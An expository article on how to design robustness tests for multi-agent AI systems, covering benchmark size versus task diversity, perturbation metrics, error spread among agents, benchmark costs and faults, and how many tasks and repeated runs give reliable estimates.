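# Benchmark size, task diversity and environmental variation in robustness tests of multi-agent AI systems

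## What a robustness test of several agents measures

In current AI research, an agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which it acts, reads the result and acts again. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or share an environment while they work on a task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-agent from multi-agent systems by the number of places where decisions are made. A program that searches the web, runs code and criticises its own drafts is still a single agent if one model instance controls the whole loop. Researchers have tried teams of agents on software repairs, financial analysis, web research and office work, and they measure them mostly on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the results.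 A robustness test measures how much a system's performance falls when conditions differ from those of the ordinary test.

Suppose five AI agents each hold one person's calendar for the next five days and must together find a 20-minute meeting that all five people can attend. No agent can open another's calendar, so they negotiate by message. One proposes a slot, the others accept or object, and the exchange ends when they announce a slot or run out of rounds. The task resembles one in *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It is easy to score because a program with access to all five calendars can check any announced slot immediately.

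A test of general knowledge needs only a list of questions and answers. According to Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation*, an agent benchmark must define the task, the tools and an environment, including its states and how they change. For the meeting, that means the calendars, the commands for reading them, the message channel and the limit on rounds. The wording of the system prompt, the format of the tool descriptions and the way the scaffold trims old messages can also change the score. Zhu and colleagues object that research groups set these differently, so nobody can tell whether a better result comes from a better model. A robustness test has to keep all of this constant except what the tester varies on purpose.

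### Size, diversity and variation

People who call a benchmark large may be counting task families, instances, conditions or runs. A task family is a kind of task, such as scheduling a meeting, from which a tester can make many instances. An instance is one concrete task with its own data and correct outcome, such as scheduling a meeting across five particular calendars. A condition is one combination of settings for everything the tester varies, such as team size, the wording of the request and the rate at which the calendar tool fails. Each thing varied is a factor, and its values are levels, so fault rates of 0, 10 and 20 percent are three levels of one factor. A run is one attempt by a system at one instance under one condition. A tester who runs a system five times on each of 1,000 sets of calendars under each of four conditions can report 20,000 runs, all from one task family.

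A generator, which is a program that fills the days with random appointments and records which slots remain free, can easily produce the 1,000 sets of calendars. The appointments differ between instances, but the length of the meeting, the form of the conversation and the definition of success stay the same. A system could therefore pass every instance with one strategy, such as asking all members about each morning in turn. Testing on more calendars from the same generator reduces the uncertainty about the score on such calendars, but does not show how well a team would write software together or divide a budget.

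Results can depend heavily on the task family. Kim and colleagues tested one single-agent design and four team designs on six benchmarks, with matched tools, prompts and computing budgets. Their nine models date from 2025 or shortly before, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the newest. On financial analysis, every team design beat the single agent, and the best raised the mean score from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 80.8 percent. On PlanCraft, a Minecraft planning task where each step depends on the last, every team design did worse than the single agent, and the worst lowered the mean from 0.568 to 0.170, a loss of 70.0 percent. Adding more finance tasks would not have revealed this loss. The experiment measured the benefit of adding agents, but a robustness result from a single task family may also fail to hold for other families.

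"Size" is best kept for the number of instances and runs, and "diversity" for the number of task families and the differences between them. Environmental variation is the range of conditions under which the environment itself behaves differently. It helps a tester only when the tester controls it. Zhu and colleagues describe BrowseComp, a benchmark for web-browsing agents that relied on live search. Pages often moved or vanished, but no one set or recorded these changes, so a failure could come from the agent or from a dead link. BrowseComp's successor, BrowseComp-Plus, replaced the live web with a stored copy, which makes results repeatable but removes the variation.

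### Three kinds of uncertainty and a model that holds them

Scheduling the meeting can fail for reasons that have little to do with how well the assistants read calendars. An instruction is ambiguous when it allows several readings with different correct outcomes. For example, if Thursday has client calls at 10:00 and 15:00, a request for "20 minutes before Thursday's client call" has two readings, and a slot at 11:00 satisfies only one of them. Partial observability means that each agent sees only part of the state of the environment, as when each assistant can see only one of the five calendars. Conditions can also change during the work. For example, someone might book a dentist appointment for Tuesday at 09:00 while the assistants are settling on that time.

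A standard model from decision theory includes each of these. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). (The online copy is dated 2013; a journal version appeared in 2002.) At each step the environment is in some state s, and each of m agents chooses an action. The environment then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ), which depends on all the agents' actions. Agent i then receives its own observation oⁱ, and the joint observations have probability O(o¹, …, oᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ, s′). All agents share one reward, R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ).

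| Element | Symbol | In the meeting example | Uncertainty that enters here |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | S | All five calendars and the messages so far | |
| Actions of agent i | Aⁱ | Propose, accept, object, ask | |
| Observations of agent i | Ωⁱ, with probabilities O | Its own calendar and the messages it receives | Hidden calendars |
| Transitions | P | A message arrives, an appointment appears | A calendar that changes |
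| Shared reward | R | 1 if the slot suits all five people and the request, otherwise 0 | An ambiguous request |

A local policy δⁱ is a rule that turns the history of agent i's own observations into its next action. The team must find a joint policy, meaning one local policy per agent, that maximises the expected sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps. With one agent, the model is an ordinary partially observable process. With two or more, the problem is much harder. Bernstein and colleagues proved that deciding whether any joint policy reaches a given reward is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, which rules out an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Testers therefore cannot, in general, compute how well a perfect team would do under a given condition, so they cannot tell how much of a fall in the score a better team would have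 avoided.

Recent work adapts the model to language. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) treats messages as part of an agent's action and adds limits on context and response length. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) add natural-language descriptions of the process, the agent's role and its history, because a language-model agent reads about its situation in text and never receives the tables P and R. This creates ambiguity when one description fits several reward functions. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) writes the true reward as a separate quantity, R*, which the agents learn about only through preferences between courses of action.

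Ambiguity can formally be treated as a case of partial observability, with the requester's intended reading as another hidden part of the state. The two still deserve separate tests because their remedies differ. Another assistant can supply a missing calendar entry, but only the requester can settle which client call was meant. Change needs a similar distinction. If appointments appear at a constant rate throughout the week, P stays the same and the dentist appointment is ordinary chance. If the calendar tool starts to drop bookings halfway through the week, P itself has changed, and what the agents inferred on Monday no longer holds on Thursday. A test described as dynamic may contain either kind of change. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a tester can separate such pressures. Its small grid game combines partial observability, noisy sensing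 and changing rules, and also varies single pressures alone.

### Robustness as a comparison between conditions

A robustness test needs at least two conditions. In the baseline condition nothing is disturbed. In the others the tester applies a perturbation, a deliberate change to the input, the tools, the environment or the team. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide accuracy under perturbation by baseline accuracy and cap the result at 1:

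robustness = min(Acc_perturbed / Acc_baseline, 1)

A ratio of 1 means that the perturbation did not change the score. Other papers use "robustness" for an absolute score. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes it as success under perturbations, and *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives two such formulas, one averaging success over all tasks and perturbations and one counting a task only if the agent solves it under every perturbation. If an unreliable calendar tool lowers one team's score from 0.90 to 0.60 and another's from 0.45 to 0.44, the first team looks more robust by the absolute measure. By the ratio, the second team looks more robust because it lost almost none of its successes, while the first lost a third. The second team's low score reflects its low baseline. Someone choosing a system for immediate use may reasonably prefer the first team, but someone studying how unreliable tools affect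 a team needs to compare its scores with and without the perturbation. Reporting both scores serves both readers.

A workflow with a higher baseline score than another can score lower once its input contains errors. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted factual errors in the input of six multi-agent workflows that answered questions drawing on several Wikipedia articles. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, a workflow whose agents formed a mesh scored 0.38 without errors and 0.08 with them. A workflow built on rounds of feedback scored 0.34 without errors and 0.28 with them. The mesh workflow kept about a fifth of its baseline score, and the feedback workflow kept about four fifths.

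The ratio has its own weaknesses. A team that schedules two of 100 meetings in the clean run and one in the perturbed run gets a robustness of 0.5 because of a single meeting, and the ratio is undefined for a team that schedules none in the clean run. Capping the ratio hides any improvement a perturbation causes. A perturbation can also make the task impossible. If the random new appointment removes the last common slot, failure is the correct outcome and the score should not fall. *AgentPerturb* (2026) therefore pairs clean and perturbed runs in a way that keeps the task valid. In its two benchmarks, where information was disturbed mattered more than how, so a robustness score means little unless the tester specifies the perturbation. Rabanser and colleagues found the same dependence on the perturbation in 15 single-agent systems, with models from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.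 Most systems scored close to the maximum under tool faults and changed data formats, but their sensitivity to paraphrased instructions varied widely.

Averages also hide variation between runs. If one team always solves the same half of the instances and another has an even chance on each, both score 0.5 on average. They differ on pass@k, the share of instances solved at least once in k runs, and pass^k, the share solved in all k runs. With five runs, the first team has 0.5 on both, while the second has an expected pass@5 of about 0.97 and a pass^5 of about 0.03. The second team's robustness is harder to test, because a success at baseline followed by a failure under perturbation may be due to chance. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it, and still found low outcome consistency in all models.

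### What several agents add

Errors can spread from one agent to another in a team. Yu and colleagues compared an error in the input that all agents shared with the same error in the input of one agent. Across three Qwen models, the shared error lowered mean accuracy over the six workflows by 16 to 27 percentage points, and the local error lowered it by roughly 2 to 4. In the meeting example, a wrong date in the request would be a shared error, and one misread calendar would be a local error. The local error could still do harm there, because only the fourth assistant can check the fourth calendar, whereas the question-answering agents could draw on a clean copy of the material elsewhere in the team. If the fourth assistant reports a busy hour as free, the others may repeat the claim until the team treats it as fact. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) calls this outcome false consensus and defines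 it as a state in which adoption of an error across the team stays above a set threshold for a set number of rounds.

Kim and colleagues report two different measures of how errors spread among agents. The first divides a team's error rate by a single agent's and comes to about 1.1 to 1.3. The second estimates the extra computation caused by failed coordination, so a value of 17 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. It is 17.2 for agents that never talk to each other and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator.

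Each agent is also part of the others' environment. When the first assistant proposes 09:00, the result depends on how the other four respond, so replacing one assistant changes the situation for all the rest even if every calendar stays the same. Hayler and colleagues isolate this effect in a guessing game where one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal with a lamp. Gemini 3 Pro lit the lamp for a cat, which worked when its partner was a copy of itself. In one episode with GPT-5.2 as the partner, GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. Neither convention is wrong, and a score for either model alone would not have predicted the failure. The choice of teammates is therefore a factor in a robustness test, like any other.

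Each added factor multiplies the number of test conditions. Someone testing a single assistant might vary the wording of the request, the fault rate of the calendar tool and the pace of new appointments, at three levels each, which makes 27 conditions. Someone testing a team might also vary its size, how much calendar detail members may disclose and which member receives faulty data. At three levels each, the six factors make 729 conditions. With 100 instances per condition and five runs per instance, the test requires 364,500 runs, each of them a conversation among several models. Kim and colleagues reached 260 configurations just by combining designs, models and benchmarks, and they cut the number of instances to 20 on the two benchmarks that were most expensive to run.

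## Why multi-agent benchmarks are small and narrow

Running several agents usually costs several times as much as running one. Providers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and every agent reads and writes tokens at every step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent splits a research question among sub-agents that search in parallel. In the company's data, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system used a little under 4 times as many tokens as a single agent.

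Kim and colleagues counted turns, where a turn is one model reading its input and responding once. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task. Three agents that worked separately averaged 11.4, three that debated averaged 26.1, and a coordinator with three sub-agents averaged 27.7. A hybrid design, in which the sub-agents could also write to each other, averaged 44.3. The curve they fitted to these averages predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, although their main experiment had no team larger than four.

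*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports what it cost to run a single agent on the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which the agent acts as a customer-service employee, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings through tools. One pass over the 50 tasks cost $10.73 with DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) and $180.49 with Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025). The robustness measures of Rabanser and colleagues require four passes: one at baseline, one with tool faults, one with a changed environment and one with paraphrased instructions. Repeating each of these five times makes 20 passes, or about $3,600 at the Opus 4.1 price. A team of agents that used 3.75 times as many tokens would cost about $13,500, and the test would still cover only 50 tasks from one family and one level of each perturbation.

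These costs are also hard to plan for. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. The lead agent waits for each group of sub-agents to finish, so one slow search can hold up the whole run. Anthropic also found that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how the sub-agents behave, so a developer who edits one prompt has reason to retest the whole system.

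### Environments and conditions

Agents edit files and run commands when they work on software tasks, so each run must start from an untouched copy of the environment. Testers therefore give each run a container, an isolated copy of the files and software that the task needs. Kim and colleagues used Docker containers for two of their six benchmarks and say they used only 20 instances of each because of the computation required. For SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix reported problems in real software projects, they shuffled the 500 instances and kept 20. For Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks in areas such as system administration and security, they took the first 20 of 86. Those 20 represent the other 66 only if the order of the list is unrelated to the kind or difficulty of the tasks.

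Developers also withdraw models while researchers are still expanding an experiment. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, so Kim and colleagues could test nine models on four benchmarks but only eight on the two that use containers. With five designs per model, this gave 180 configurations on the first four benchmarks and 80 on the other two, for a total of 260.

One run per instance in all 260 configurations comes to 17,350 runs, all in the baseline condition. Adding the three perturbations of Rabanser and colleagues would raise the number to 69,400, and running everything five times would raise it to 347,000. Even without perturbations, Kim and colleagues could not vary every property of a team across all models and benchmarks. They tried teams of up to nine agents with only two Gemini models, and tested mixtures of models on only one benchmark, in 13 configurations.

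Anthropic defends small tests, at least early in development. Its developers began with about 20 queries that represented real use, and they advise others to start that way instead of waiting until they have hundreds of test cases. They argue that early changes have large effects. A new prompt might raise the success rate from 30 to 80 percent, and a handful of queries is enough to detect that. This advice does not apply to most robustness tests. Tool faults only slightly reduced the accuracy of most systems that Rabanser and colleagues tested, and 20 queries cannot reliably detect such a small drop.

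### What a correct task costs

People designed τ-bench's tools and wrote its scenarios by hand, and a language model helped fill the database. Each task has a customer with a request, a policy the agent must follow and an expected final state of the database. A program compares the expected state with the state the agent leaves. Scoring a run this way costs almost nothing, but the score is reliable only if the expected state is correct.

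Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or specification. The *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set, which keeps the other 26, describes the faults. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details or a value of the wrong data type. Others required an action that the policy forbids, such as cancelling a flight that the customer had no right to cancel. Some descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks were impossible because they referred to dates in the past. *SABER* (2025) reports similar faults from a separate check that also covered τ-bench's retail tasks. In one task, the customer asks to pay "with the credit card" but has several on file.

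To find such faults, a checker has to read the policy, look up the customer's records, work out which actions the policy permits and compare the result with the answer key. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend also reading the full record of each run: the instructions, every action, the tools' replies and the grader's decision. They did this for the airline tasks and concluded that errors and ambiguities had led the benchmark to understate the pass^5 of leading agents by nearly 50 percent. Unfair tasks lower pass^5 sharply because an agent that has to guess the expected reading of an ambiguous request will rarely guess right in all five runs.

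The highest accuracy among the 13 agents on Princeton's page for all 50 tasks is 58.8 percent. Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an agent with 83.1 percent accuracy on the 26 clean tasks. Part of the difference may be because the deleted tasks were also harder. A wrong answer key can also distort comparisons between agents. If the key violates the policy, an agent that follows the policy fails the task, while a careless agent may pass.

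Impossible tasks make an agent's loss of accuracy under a perturbation look smaller. Suppose 24 of a benchmark's 50 tasks are impossible, and an agent solves 20 of the 26 sound tasks at baseline and 15 under the perturbation. Its accuracy falls from 77 to 58 percent on the sound tasks, but from 40 to 30 percent on all 50. The impossible tasks roughly halve the loss in percentage points, though the ratio of perturbed to baseline accuracy stays at 0.75. Ambiguous tasks distort the ratio as well. If an agent guesses the right reading at baseline and the wrong one under the perturbation, the test records a loss that the perturbation did not cause.

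With the same share of faults, a 500-task benchmark would include 240 faulty tasks, and its average score would be more precise but no closer to the truth. Princeton repaired the benchmark by deleting about half its tasks. *SABER* instead corrected the tasks and clarified the policies, and its release, τ-Bench Verified, kept the original coverage. Corrections continued for years after τ-bench appeared in 2024. According to the software vendor Future AGI, the 2026 version of the benchmark included more than 75 task fixes.

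Tasks for teams need further checks. In the meeting example, someone must confirm that the five calendars have a slot in common, that the permitted messages are enough to find it, and that no assistant can work out the answer alone. A generator can make these checks for calendars, which makes tasks easier to produce, but many kinds of work have no such program.

### Why researchers reuse single-agent tasks

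Existing benchmarks save researchers this work because they come with an environment, a scoring program and published results for comparison. Where one agent can attempt the tasks, researchers can also test whether a team does better than one agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) found that papers on training teams of agents repeatedly reported gains on benchmarks designed for single agents.

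Zhang objects that such benchmarks mostly record whether the system solved the task, and almost any system solves more tasks with more computation. A team might score higher because its members coordinate well or because they make more attempts. The second effect can be large. Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, the web-browsing benchmark. On an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2 percent. According to Anthropic, multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by giving single agents and teams the same amount of computation, which few earlier comparisons had done.

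Reuse also creates a problem for robustness tests that equal budgets do not solve. When one agent can find everything a task requires, a team can lose a message or a member and still succeed because another agent does all the work. This cannot happen in the meeting task, because the fourth calendar is available only through the fourth assistant. A team's score on software repairs may therefore stay high despite a communication fault that would ruin its work on a task where information is divided among the agents.

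Many evaluations of teams have used even simpler tasks. Kim and colleagues note that researchers had mostly tested multi-agent systems on problems without an environment, such as the short programming exercises in HumanEval. Scores on these exercises rise with the number of agents, to 89 percent with five, because voting among independent attempts can correct errors. In a longer task, each agent works from the results of earlier actions, so a mistake can spoil later steps.

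### What audits of benchmarks count

Zhang's survey audits benchmarks for four measures: task success, the time saved by working in parallel, the quality of collaboration, and the overhead of coordination, which includes token costs and the spread of errors. Zhang calls a benchmark native to multi-agent systems if it reports at least three of the four. Most benchmarks in the survey, including SWE-bench for software and WebArena for web browsing, report only task success. τ-bench reports task success and partly covers overhead. No open benchmark in the survey covers all four measures.

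Zhang alone selected the works in the survey, keeping 84 of the 116 considered, which run up to May 2026. Eighteen of the 84 are benchmarks, and Zhang warns against treating the counts as figures for the whole field. The audit gives little information about diversity because its four criteria concern what a benchmark measures, and a benchmark with one task family and an unchanging environment could meet all four. Zhang recommends grouping tasks by length and adding controlled attacks to each task, which would vary the conditions. Length matters because the AI company Moonshot reports that its Kimi K2.6 system coordinates up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps, and Zhang found no open benchmark with runs that long.

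Zhang considers *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) the closest of the open benchmarks to what is needed. It has six scenarios. In four of them the agents share a goal: they write a research proposal, build a structure in Minecraft, diagnose a faulty database or develop software. These four have 100 test cases each, 400 in all. The agents have conflicting goals in the other two, which are Werewolf, a game of deception between two groups, and a negotiation over shared resources. The researchers adapted some tasks from earlier work and had a language model write others, which people then checked and refined.

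The benchmark is unusually diverse, with six task families, but most of its size comes from instances within them. Its 100 research cases differ mainly in topic, and its 100 Minecraft cases differ mainly in what the agents must build. Runs are also short, with at most 5 rounds for research and 20 for Minecraft.

The published scores come from five models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that the ranking of models depends heavily on the task family. GPT-4o-mini had the best task score in research, Minecraft, software and bargaining. Llama 3.1 70B was best at diagnosing databases, with 53.0 points out of 100 against 45.0 for GPT-4o-mini, and Llama 3.3 70B was best at Werewolf, with 36.3 against 14.1. The ranking also depends on which score a benchmark reports. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest task score of the five models, 0.21,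 but the highest coordination score, 75.0, which a language model awards after reading the agents' messages and plans.

### One experiment across six task families

Kim and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how conclusions about teams depend on the tasks. They compared four team designs with a single agent that had up to ten steps per instance. In the independent design, three agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, a coordinator assigned work to three sub-agents in up to five rounds and checked the results. In the decentralised design, three agents debated for three rounds. The hybrid design combined a coordinator with some direct messages between sub-agents.

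The table shows the single agent's mean success rate, and the highest and lowest reported team results as changes relative to the single agent.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Instances | Single agent | Highest team result | Lowest team result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 50 | 0.349 | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, about +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 100 | 0.318 | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, about −35% |
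| WorkBench | Office work | 100 | 0.629 | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, about −11% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 100 | 0.568 | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 20 | 0.522 | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 20 | 0.344 | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |

Records of the runs suggest why finance and planning had such different results. A question about a merger divides easily. One agent read the news about regulation, another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent did its searches one after another, with too little depth and breadth. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. The centralised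 team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents. Only the crafting agent did anything useful, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team's messages also used up part of the budget.

On the finance benchmark, all four team designs gained at least 57 percent over the single agent on average over nine models, while on PlanCraft all four lost at least 39 percent. A researcher who had used only one of these benchmarks would have concluded that teams are either much better or much worse than single agents. Neither result looks like a sampling accident, and more instances from the same family would have made the researcher more confident. The average change over all six benchmarks is −0.3 percent, which describes neither case. The ranking of designs also depends on the family. The independent design came last on five benchmarks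 and first on Terminal-Bench, although its lead over the single agent there was tiny and rests on 20 instances.

Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1. Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) scored almost the same, even though the researchers had partly calibrated the scores to team results they had already seen. A general measure of difficulty would therefore not have revealed the important difference between the two, which was whether the work could be divided. A diverse benchmark needs task families that differ in such properties. Six subjects that can all be divided as easily as financial research would add little.

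### How far the results generalise

Kim and colleagues used these results to fit a regression equation that predicts the success rate of new configurations from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. They tested it by repeatedly fitting the equation to four fifths of the configurations and predicting the rest. The cross-validated R² was 0.373, which means the predictions explained about 37% of the variation in success rates. A much simpler equation with only ability, number of tools and number of agents reached 0.360, so the 16 additional parameters, which include every measure of coordination, improved the predictions very little.

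The equation was better at choosing a design than at predicting a score. It picked the best of the five designs for 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for a random choice and 54 percent for a rule that used only the model's ability. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so the equation had been fitted to results from each kind of task. On BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that the hybrid design would be best for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, but that design was best for none of them.

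The regression's 260 configurations provide plenty of data on differences between models, but they come from only six benchmarks, so there are only six cases for any property of the benchmark, such as the number of tools. When Kim and colleagues clustered the results by benchmark, the p-value for the number of tools rose from below 0.001 to 0.172, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for their finding that inefficient coordination does more harm on tasks with many tools rose from 0.002 to 0.205. These effects may still be real, but six benchmarks are too few to confirm them.

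The same check weakens a rule of thumb that the paper presents as its most robust finding, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. The single agent's score was still a significant predictor of success overall, but the term for the shrinking benefit of extra agents was not significant (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues also report that the threshold was correct in 94 percent of 16 cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In the table, however, the decentralised team gained on WorkBench, where the single agent scored 0.629, and the centralised team lost heavily on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored 0.344. The threshold is a reasonable first guess for an unfamiliar task family.

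Kim and colleagues measured the spread of errors as extra computation, and used one value per team design for all six benchmarks. The values were 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures therefore cannot show whether a coordinator limits errors as well in planning as in finance. In the regression, this measure had no significant effect of its own on success.

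These results concern the benefit of using a team, but robustness may depend on the task family just as much. If an agent in the finance team receives a faulty document, the other two can still complete their parts, whereas a wrong step in PlanCraft changes the starting point for every later step. Until someone perturbs the same teams on several task families, a robustness result from one family should be taken to apply only to that family.

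### Is a narrow benchmark enough for a narrow use?

A company that sells financial analysis could argue that it does not need to know how its agents behave in Minecraft. Kim and colleagues' results support this up to a point. The company would have concluded from the average over six families that teams make no difference, but it would have found a design that helps a great deal by testing on 50 finance questions. For a fixed budget, it would learn more from 200 of its own questions than from 200 tasks spread over unrelated subjects.

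A company needs to test with its own questions, because two tasks on the same subject can have different structures. The questions in Finance Agent take an expert 15 to 30 minutes and often divide into separate searches. If a company's analysts build long calculations in which each figure depends on the previous one, their work may resemble PlanCraft more than Finance Agent. A single product can also involve several kinds of work. Anthropic instructs its research system to use one agent for simple fact-finding, two to four for comparisons and sometimes more than ten for complex research, so a test with only one kind of question would be too narrow even for Anthropic's own purposes.

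Even a benchmark with a narrow range of tasks should test them under varied conditions. The company will replace its model, its data providers will change their formats, and customers will phrase the same request in different ways. In the test with newer models, which used the same web-research tasks throughout, the independent design did 22.2 percent worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but 11.1 percent better with Gemini 3.0 Pro. A company that chose its design using one model would have to test again before switching to the other. The airline tasks of τ-bench also test a narrow use, and Kirgis and colleagues found failures that the pass^5 scores did not show and that would probably be catastrophic in real customer service.

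Whether the company can rely on a narrow test depends largely on how much it controls what reaches the agents. If its software accepts only a fixed form with a company name and a reporting period, a test with many such forms under many conditions covers most of what can happen. If customers can type anything, some will ask for kinds of work the test didn't cover, and the company also needs to know whether the agents recognise such requests or attempt them anyway.

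## How many tasks and repeated runs a robustness claim needs

A system that succeeds on 10 of 20 tasks might succeed on 8 or 13 of the next 20. The observed 50 percent is an estimate of its success rate on tasks of that kind, and the standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true rate. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If the true rate is p, a single result has variance p(1 − p), and the mean of n independent results has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that variance:

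standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If estimates of a success rate are normally distributed, about 95 percent of them lie within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. When the true rate is 50 percent, that margin is ±22 percentage points with 20 tasks, the number Kim and colleagues used on their two container benchmarks. It is ±10 points with 100 tasks and ±5 with 400, so halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

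The normal approximation works badly for small samples, especially when the success rate is near 0 or 100 percent. For 19 successes in 20 tasks, it gives an interval from 85 to 105 percent. For 20 successes in 20, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many small tests with known success rates and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results, also produced intervals that were too narrow. After a perfect score, its interval has no width either, because every sample drawn from 20 successes contains only successes.

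Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The first is the Wilson interval, which contains every success rate p for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error computed from p instead of from the observed score. It runs from 76 to 99 percent for 19 successes in 20, and from 84 to 100 percent for 20 in 20. The second is a Bayesian interval, computed by assuming that all success rates are equally likely before the test and updating on the results. For 20 successes in 20, it is almost the same as the Wilson interval.

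### Differences between tasks and between runs

All these intervals assume independent results, which repeated runs of one task are not. Repeats can still differ a great deal. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes a benchmark as a sample of tasks in which each task i has its own success probability pᵢ. The error in the score then has two sources, the choice of tasks and the luck of each run. If μ is the mean of the pᵢ, the variance of a single result splits exactly into two parts:

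μ(1 − μ) = variance of pᵢ across tasks + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part is the variance between tasks and the second is the variance within them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data noise and prediction noise. With n tasks and K runs of each, the tester averages the first part over n tasks and the second over nK runs:

error² = (between + within/K)/n

Repeating runs wastes money if a team always solves the same half of its tasks, because its results vary only between tasks. If the team instead has a 50% chance of solving each task, all the variance is within tasks, and a repeat improves the estimate of its success rate as much as a new task would.

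Real systems lie between these extremes. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) tested 12 models as single agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Except for one missing combination, each model attempted every task three times in each of five scaffolds at each of three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5 percent of single attempts, with a pass@3 of 75.1 percent and a pass^3 of 48.8 percent. If its chance of passing had been 62.5 percent on every task, its pass@3 would have been 94.7 percent and its pass^3 24.4 percent. If it had always solved the same tasks, both would have been 62.5 percent.

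The gap between pass@3 and pass^3 is the share of tasks with mixed results, which determines the variance within tasks. Astra passed one or two of its three attempts on 26.3 percent of tasks. Three mixed results have a sample variance of 1/3 and three identical results have a variance of 0, so the average variance within tasks is 0.263/3, or 0.088. The total variance is 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234, which leaves 0.147 for the variance between tasks, about 63 percent of the total.

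These figures pool all 15 combinations of scaffold and effort, while Koc and colleagues computed pass@3 and pass^3 within each combination. The 63 percent therefore includes cases where Astra reliably solves a task in one scaffold and reliably fails it in another. This hardly matters for a tester who uses one scaffold at one effort level, because Astra's mean scores in the 15 combinations range from 53.7 to 66.7 percent, and these differences make up only about 1 percent of the between part. For a tester who averages over several scaffolds, 0.147 is an upper limit on the variance between tasks. Some of that variance would average out, and running a task in a second scaffold would usually reduce the error more than repeating it in the first, but the pooled figures do not show by how much.

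For a single setting with Astra's variances, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 4.1 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 |

No number of repeats on 100 tasks can bring the error below 3.8 points, because the between part remains. A tester with unused tasks should therefore run those first. Repeats make more sense when somebody still has to write the tasks. If a new task costs t dollars to write and check, and a run costs r dollars, the error for a given budget is smallest at

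K = √((t/r) × (within/between))

An attempt by Astra cost $1.10 on average. At a hypothetical $100 per new task, the best plan is about seven runs of each.

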